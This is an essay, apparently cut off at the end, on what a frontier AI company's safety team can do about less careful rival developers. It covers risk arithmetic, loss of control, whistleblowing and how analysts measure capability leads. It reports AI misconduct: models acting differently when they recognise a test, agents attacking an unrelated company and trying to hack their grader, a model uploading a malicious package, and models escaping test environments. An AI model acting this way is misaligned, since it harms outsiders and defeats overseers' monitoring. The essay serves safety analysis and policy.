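# Less careful developers of advanced AI and what one company's safety team can do about them

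## Less careful developers and the safety team at a rival company

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are several, in more than one country, and some take less care than others. A frontier developer's safety team works to find, measure and reduce severe risks from its own company's models. Even if the team does this well, the company and everyone else are still exposed to models that rivals build with less care.

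Suppose company A tests a new model before release and finds that it behaves well when it can recognise a test and worse when it cannot. The safety team traces the fault to one stage of training, repeats that stage and checks the result, which takes three months. Company B, a few weeks behind, trains a similar model by similar methods. It either skips the test or dismisses the result, then releases the model with the fault. Company A's delay is an example of a safety tax, the time, money or performance a developer gives up by building safely rather than carelessly. The delay gave company A a safer model but did nothing to fix company B's, and B may have overtaken it in the meantime.

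Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each faulty model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, and that the repair lowers the chance for A's model to 1%. With both models faulty, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. After the repair it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%. Company A has removed four fifths of the risk from its own model and about two fifths of the total. If there were four more developers like B, the same three months of work would lower the total only from about 26% to about 23%.

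At the end of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly made a choice similar to company A's. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment in general, whereas company A had one known fault to repair. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Gangwar asked whether anyone else would slow down too.

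### Frontier models, misalignment and loss of control

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes a huge body of text and other data. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards successful attempts. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Frontier models, those at or near the top in capability, cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Many now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

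Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this can happen in more than one way. The reward in training is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find ways to earn it without doing what the developers want. Even a well-chosen reward acts on a system's behaviour, and the reasons for that behaviour stay largely unknown. Many different aims could have produced the same good behaviour in training, and the difference may show only in situations unlike the training. Testing helps less than one would hope, because frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A system that is not hostile to people could still do great harm as a by-product of pursuing its aims,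 for instance by using up resources that people need.

Experts disagree about how likely this is on a large scale. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes seriously threaten humanity's survival or that they do not threaten it at all. Given this disagreement, an informed developer could take less care than company A without being foolish or malicious.

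"Loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that they share the idea that people can no longer effectively manage, direct or interrupt what an AI system does. The definitions differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as permanent, while the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, refers to "no clear path to regaining control".

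Their own proposal sorts cases by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and how hard the event is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. They caution that none of these boundaries is exact.

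Stix and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from misalignment. A malfunction could cause loss of control too, so a company that had solved alignment would still face some risk. Much depends on where a company deploys the model, which tools and resources the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. Company B could therefore make the shared fault worse without changing the model, by giving it wider permissions than Company A would.

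A developer's carelessness can harm other companies. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. Hugging Face had no part in deciding how OpenAI trained or confined those agents.

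No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the episode looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, but he also wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Gangwar mentions one in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

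People can also deliberately use an AI system to harm outsiders. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Most of the people harmed by weak safeguards will be neither the developer nor its customers.

### Four kinds of developer

Discussions of this problem often call developers "rogue" or "unaligned", but these words cover at least four kinds of organisation that a safety team would have to deal with quite differently.

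A careless developer knows of a danger, or could easily find out about it, but does not spend time on it. Carelessness is tempting because, according to Rendall and colleagues, artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes with that goal in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

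The sincerely more optimistic developer has looked at much the same evidence as company A and concluded that the danger is small. It does not think it is cutting corners, so appealing to its conscience will not work. Several such developers together are more dangerous than any one of them because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the least cautious decides for all. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors will tend to coincide and the true figure would be lower, though not below 10%.

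In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky strongly rejected the familiar picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the parties would prefer joint restraint, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. If Karnofsky is right, some developers are racing because they want to, and an offer to slow down together would not give them anything they want. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, now works for Anthropic, one of the competitors, and may be inclined to think the others less troubled than they are. But his view fits the disagreement among experts better than the idea that everyone is secretly afraid.

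A developer might instead have harmful aims. It could be a government that wants to use AI to repress its own population, or a criminal group running a stolen model. Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could make totalitarian rule last. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home too. Such a developer may still take great care to make its system obey.

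A developer working in secret differs from other developers in how little outsiders can see. It may be a state project behind classification rules, or a faction inside a company that uses the company's computers and models without the knowledge of the board or the safety team. Such a developer can have any aim and take any degree of care, and a classified project might even employ more cautious people than company A does. Outsiders have no way of knowing whether it does, and they cannot catch its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race is likely to promote secrecy, although they do not yet see the level of secrecy between the United States and China that went with the nuclear arms race.

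"Rogue" fits developers that work in secret, break the law or have harmful aims, but not the careless or optimistic ones, who work openly and mostly legally. "Less careful" is a broader term and only a comparison. It describes a developer that accepts a higher chance of catastrophe than the company whose safety team is making the judgement. By someone else's standard, that company may itself be the less careful one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry "still woefully inadequate".

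An "unaligned developer", in any of these senses, differs from a misaligned AI. A well-meaning developer can build a system that does something the developer did not intend, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. If a malicious developer succeeds at alignment, the system is dangerous because it does what the developer wants. A method for making AI do what its developer intends would therefore reduce the risk from company B but could increase the risk from a would-be dictator. Some risk remains even when the developer means well and the system is aligned. Rendall and colleagues warn that states whose AI does not prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to states whose AI does.

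### The work of a safety team

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four areas on which Amodei says companies should spend any time they gain by slowing down: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. These areas roughly describe what safety staff do.

Operational excellence means fixing weaknesses in monitoring, data handling, training environments and sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off part of a computer system. Alignment research aims to keep models safe as they grow more capable. Interpretability research tries to explain unexpected behaviour by examining what happens inside a model, but its methods remain limited. Testing has to improve because powerful models may evade assessment. In the example of company A, testing found the fault, interpretability might have helped to trace it, and alignment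 work fixed it. Stix and colleagues would add threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a particular use could go wrong, and a rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires.

People disagree about whether all this is enough. Thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good operations and moderate caution will also be enough for much more capable systems. On Thezvi's view, company A's repaired model might still be seriously dangerous, and company B's conduct would be only part of the problem.

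### From AI races to the minefield

The worry about less careful developers predates the companies that now share it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether the first project to reach superintelligence could take over the world, a prospect that would give everyone a reason to hurry. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of developers competing to finish first. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

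While this writing described the race as a whole, Karnofsky (2022) considered what one participant should do if it may be about to build something very powerful. In *Racing through a minefield*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed that AI able to automate scientific and technical progress could arrive this century, that such systems might form dangerous aims of their own, and that it could be hard to tell whether a given system had. A developer may then cause a disaster itself by hurrying, or let someone less cautious take the lead by waiting. He compared this to several parties racing across a minefield where a single explosion could endanger them all.

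Karnofsky hoped for containment, in which cautious parties could together, at every moment, stop incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or at least stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. The measures he listed for this were alignment research, measuring and demonstrating the danger, deals to avoid a race, selective information sharing, state-led monitoring, and the prompt use of safe AI for defence. He did not expect market incentives to produce these on their own, because making a system safe enough to sell may take much less effort than making it robustly safe. Even if safety took only about 10% more effort, he found the situation nerve-wracking because many parties might not make that extra effort.

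The argument has the awkward implication that cautious developers must keep building, because if they stop, the incautious end up with the stronger systems. Amodei defends Anthropic's place near the front partly by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". For thezvi, that concession is most of the case against the strategy, because Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

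Much therefore depends on whether a developer that thinks it is cautious is right, and Karnofsky left that problem open. He wrote that, in principle, a developer should deploy a system when holding it back would be riskier. But to compare those risks, the developer must judge how safe its own system is and how dangerous and imminent everyone else's are. It can't easily know any of these things, and he expected developers to err in their own favour.

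## What a safety team decides, what it can argue for and what it cannot reach

In the example of company A, the safety team found the fault and repaired it. But a safety team can't normally delay a release for three months on its own authority. The company's leadership decides that, after hearing from the team and from the people responsible for sales and investment. The team has even less influence over company B. To change what B does, it usually has to persuade A's leadership, which then has to persuade B or a government with power over B.

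A safety team can usually decide which risks to study, which tests to run with the staff and computing power it has, and what to write in its own assessment. It can argue for a delay, tighter security or a new law. It has no say over B's training runs and may not know they are happening.

| Means | Who must approve | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Research managers, who allot staff and computing power | The company's own models; rivals' models if the method gets out and is cheap to copy |
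| Publication | Managers, lawyers and often security staff | Researchers at rival companies, academics, regulators |
| Release advice | Leadership, which can overrule the team | The company's users and anyone its model could harm |
| Security requirements | Leadership and the head of security; engineers must carry them out | Thieves, and whoever would run a stolen model |
| Outside testing | Leadership and lawyers, plus the outside assessor, who must accept the terms | The company's own leadership and the public; rivals if they admit assessors too |
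| Policy advice | Policy staff, lawyers and leadership | Legislators, and through them the developers they can regulate |
| Public warning | Leadership, if the company issues it; nobody, if staff speak for themselves and accept the consequences | The public, legislators, staff at other companies |

### Where influence is lost

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates most of these limits. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers used these steps to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that AI company staff were talking that summer about new models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood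 Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

The argument therefore reached the company's leaders. But if the more opaque designs also make models more capable, a company that gives them up alone may fall behind. OpenAI's research leaders later wrote, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that keeping frontier models monitorable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". As worded, this does not commit OpenAI to any restraint of its own, and no safety researcher there could have made the other companies agree.

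Secrecy makes such an agreement harder to check. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, what it called "employee-like access" to its systems. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic told its own employees to share information with METR's staff but to hold back some categories because of the risk of leaks. These included model architectures, the internal designs that worried Balesni. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect them, and it may also be right that a leak would help less careful developers.

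Governments mostly hear from staff whose job is to represent the company. When the New York City Council questioned AI developers on 5 October 2026, Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google sent policy staff. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the company representatives how they quantified the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). OpenAI's safety staff may well have estimates, but Dwyer didn't give the council one.

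### Staff, computing power and time

The best-known promise of resources to a safety team ended badly. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. That December the team published its first results, which described a method that might let people supervise such systems. The following April, OpenAI fired team member Leopold Aschenbrenner and former member Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

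The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing fast. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total. A team that negotiates such a pledge should ask for a share of current computing power, a delivery schedule and someone outside the team to check that it arrives.

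Leadership can also give a team time. After their models broke out of test environments in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026)). It later postponed a training run, which gave safety staff more time. Outsiders cannot learn from a pause or a statement of priorities what share of staff and computing power goes to safety work.

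How much a safety team can do with those resources depends on how cautious the company's leadership is. A careful developer with a long lead can demand strong evidence that a model is safe before using it, even if that takes months. A developer that takes misalignment seriously but is in a hurry will accept safeguards that cause little delay. An incautious developer talks about AI risk but does little about misalignment, and perhaps ten employees out of a thousand are seriously worried. Those ten have almost no power to stop anything, so whatever they do has to be less trouble to the company than firing them would be.

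Such a group might monitor the AI agents that the company uses internally, build demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, or do alignment research. Safety researchers disagree about how much it would achieve. Ten people in a company of a thousand are 1% of the staff, but optimists think they might get 3% of the computing power, because the company could want some of their monitoring for other reasons. Sceptics guess nearer 0.3%, because leadership would value the group's work less than other research. They also say that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work, since even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. Checking agents' logs afterwards, without blocking anything, may be about as much as colleagues will tolerate.

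The company can also stop such a group from publishing its demonstrations. Still, if company B has ten people like this, they are the most likely to use what company A's team publishes, and they will need methods that a few people can apply without permission.

### What staff can do on their own

An employee who disagrees usually starts by objecting internally. Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, did so at OpenAI. Korbak had pressed for models that people can monitor and argued that METR was not getting enough access for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI fired all three in autumn 2026.

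OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. Its investigators had been looking for the source of a news story about the design of its newest model, and they suspected Greenblatt. Balesni and Korbak had talked to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, sometimes with disappearing messages. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, though it said the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the leaker. The researchers said in an open letter that they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI fired her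 for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. OpenAI says its investigation found a more serious breach of trust than the letter describes, but hasn't said what it was, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He isn't neutral, but that fear would be natural even if OpenAI had good grounds. He wants clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. Until a company has such rules, an employee would be wise to get written permission that names the person, the subject and the channel.

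Employees who report to a public authority have some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

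California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the people who build the models. It does not extend to posts on social media or conversations with a nonprofit. Menin has proposed that New York City give whistleblowers a share of any fines that result from their reports, but the council had not passed the bill by its October hearing.

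Employees had even less protection before the Californian act. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to use non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Californian law now meets part of the requests on anonymous reporting and retaliation.

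A letter does more when its recipient can block what it opposes. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, joined by Nobel laureates, law professors and civil society groups, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to stop the company from taking control away from its nonprofit parent (NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*). The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI also faced other pressures, including a lawsuit by Elon Musk, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. In 2026, staff of several companies signed another letter, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which called for slower AI development.

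### Two departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and not on a safety team. He was at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. He raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered a safety role there, but told an interviewer that even this "felt like being complicit in the race" (Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the decade ended. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

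Coxon did not claim to have uncovered misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what would happen as the pressure grew (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). His posts made a forecast and also reported what his colleagues believed. Two of those colleagues publicly backed the report while still employed at Anthropic. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, a longer period than Coxon's post gave.

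Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee and a ban on superintelligence, but the Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). One senior Democrat said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Coxon's posts may have contributed to this. But METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come out less than two weeks before the posts, and Coxon himself called it a shock, so nobody can say how much his resignation added.

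The doubts about Coxon concern his publicity. A Fox News presenter asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement had been trying to book him for an interview that same day. It cited an email and two people who knew of the arrangement. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation on promotion before he posted, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the posts. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site, objects that the Fox question covered the whole campaign.

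If Pirate Wires is right, the answer on Fox was misleading. The email is dated the day after the posts, so it does not contradict what he told the Post. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not challenge his claims about the risk. Still, anyone planning a public warning should disclose such help at the start, because otherwise coverage will focus on the help instead of the warning.

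Joe Benton, who did belong to Anthropic's safety team, had left to join METR about ten days before Coxon, with much less publicity. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that governments will not have the will to restrain these companies while outsiders cannot see what is happening inside them. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near-misses, and have independent assessors verify that they met minimum safety standards. He planned to contribute by showing that independent checks can work. That takes longer than writing a viral post, but it will be easier to judge whether it succeeded.

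### Leaving or staying

Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because they fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The strength of the first worry depends on the company. At a developer with only a few safety staff, one resignation may end the monitoring of its agents. Anthropic has many people willing to put safeguards in place, so it can more easily spare one of them for METR. Coxon's departure didn't reduce anyone's safety work, because he was making models more capable.

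People who leave can speak more freely, but Hubinger and Marks achieved much of the same effect without resigning. They also still knew the company's current work, which a former employee knows less about each month. Balesni, too, had said publicly while at OpenAI that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. OpenAI denies that such statements cost him his job, but an employee in his position now has to consider that they might have.

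Employees also affect rivals by choosing where to work. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that "almost without fail" those companies take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is a chief executive's account of his own recruiting, with no figures, but it suggests that a resignation will affect an employer more if it names a practice the employer could change. Many people who leave give no such reason, and some leave because the work is unpleasant or they can do better research elsewhere, so a departure alone is weak evidence about a company's safety policies.

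The case for staying is strongest for employees who can point to decisions that would have gone differently without them. It is weaker for those who stay mainly because they hope to have influence later, since that hope can justify staying no matter what happens.

### How to recognise a team that has lost its influence

When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). An outsider can do little with a remark as general as that. Other signs are easier to check:

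- The company promised staff or computing power, and the team can't say how much of it has arrived.
- The team hears about a training run, a change of design or a release date only after others have settled it.
- Bad test results never move a date, and leadership rejects recommendations without giving a written reason.
- The company narrows what outside assessors may see or publish. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from a 2026 pilot. A company can have good security reasons for this, so the team should know what they are.
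- Staff stop putting objections in writing, or stop talking to outsiders whom they have permission to talk to.
- Experienced people leave and the company doesn't replace them, or hands their work to a group that answers to product managers.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so a team should keep a dated record of what it recommended, who decided, and what changed as a result. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove the team has influence, since the team may have stopped recommending anything leadership would refuse. An outsider judging the team can ask what happened to its most recent recommendation that would have required serious money or time from the company.

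## Estimating who is ahead and how careful they are

Company A can more easily take three months for its repair if company B is a year behind than if B is a few weeks behind. The repair also does more good if B is careful too. So the safety team has to estimate A's lead and how careful B is, mostly from outside B. A developer's lead is the number of months a rival needs to match what the developer can do now.

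### How analysts measure a lead

The usual method is to give many models the same tests. A rival's lag is then estimated from the age of the leader's models that the rival's newest model can match. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158.

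Epoch used the index to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

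The size of the gap depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, a little above GPT-5 and a little below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Taken at face value, these scores put K2.6 between five and eight months behind. But the plausible range for its score runs from 148 to 159, so it may have equalled Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. Epoch's method favours the follower. It recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results, and treats an open-weight model as level if it wins at least 5% of those comparisons. If Epoch compared central scores instead, the average gap would be six months.

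Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI separately found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current gap at about six and a half months and quotes President Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, as saying "six to nine". Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, competition from other American companies, rather than Chinese ones, probably limits how long an American company can wait.

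An average over many subjects can hide the capability that worries a safety team most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

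AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms that a real company would have. It also warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. It could not tell whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

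Developers' own scores are the least reliable. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested K3 on writing attacks against known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. Moonshot's figures may all be accurate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones.

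### Unreleased models and secret projects

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but American companies may keep their strongest models internal for months before that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven because there is evidence that Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them. The two months are the author's own guess. Between two American companies, the correction could widen or narrow the gap, because both hold models back and neither knows what the other has.

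A secret state project has no release date to count from, so a safety team can't learn anything about it from an index. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither government, nor any company working under them, has a reason to disclose its real progress or difficulties. Outsiders learned in January 2025 how narrow the gap had become only because the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to release its R1 model.

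Some analysts try to fill this gap by counting the resources a country has for building AI. The most useful one to count is computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is roughly half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Counts of other resources, such as electricity, are less informative. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chips do limit what a hidden project could train, though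 only loosely if the project could commandeer a company's computers.

The indices measure how far behind a rival is, which can differ from how long it will take to catch up. Suppose an index shows that company B's best model today equals company A's best model of four months ago. B might need much longer than four months to match A's newest model if that model depends on a method B hasn't found, and less if B has just bought a great many chips. The two figures are equal only when both companies progress at a steady speed. Amodei believes that progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026. If so, a four-month lead now represents a larger difference in capability than it did a year ago.

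### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose company A puts off a training run by six weeks, about as long as Anthropic did at the end of 2026. If its lead is four months, or about 17 weeks, the delay uses up about a third of it. The table gives the same calculation for other leads. Seven months is Epoch's average lag for Chinese models, and nine months includes ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models.

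| True lead | Share used by a six-week delay | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | under 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 35% | about 11 weeks |
| 7 months | 20% | about 24 weeks |
| 9 months | 15% | 33 weeks |

If A believes its lead is four months but it is really two, A expects to have 11 weeks left after a six-week delay and will actually have fewer than three. If its lead is only one month, as it might be over another American company, the same delay puts it about two weeks behind. Two six-week delays would use 12 of the 17 weeks in a four-month lead, and with a two-month lead the second would put A behind.

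The calculation assumes that B continues at the same speed and that a six-week delay sets A back six weeks. A may lose less, for instance if its researchers spend the time on experiments that improve the next run. Still, the choice of row matters more than any of these refinements. A team that reports a lead to its leadership should therefore give a range, name the rival and the capability, and date the estimate. It should also say what A would do if its lead were at the bottom of the range.

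### What outsiders can learn about care

Outsiders cannot observe how high a chance of catastrophe a developer accepts, but they can read what it publishes, test the models it releases and watch what it does when something goes wrong.

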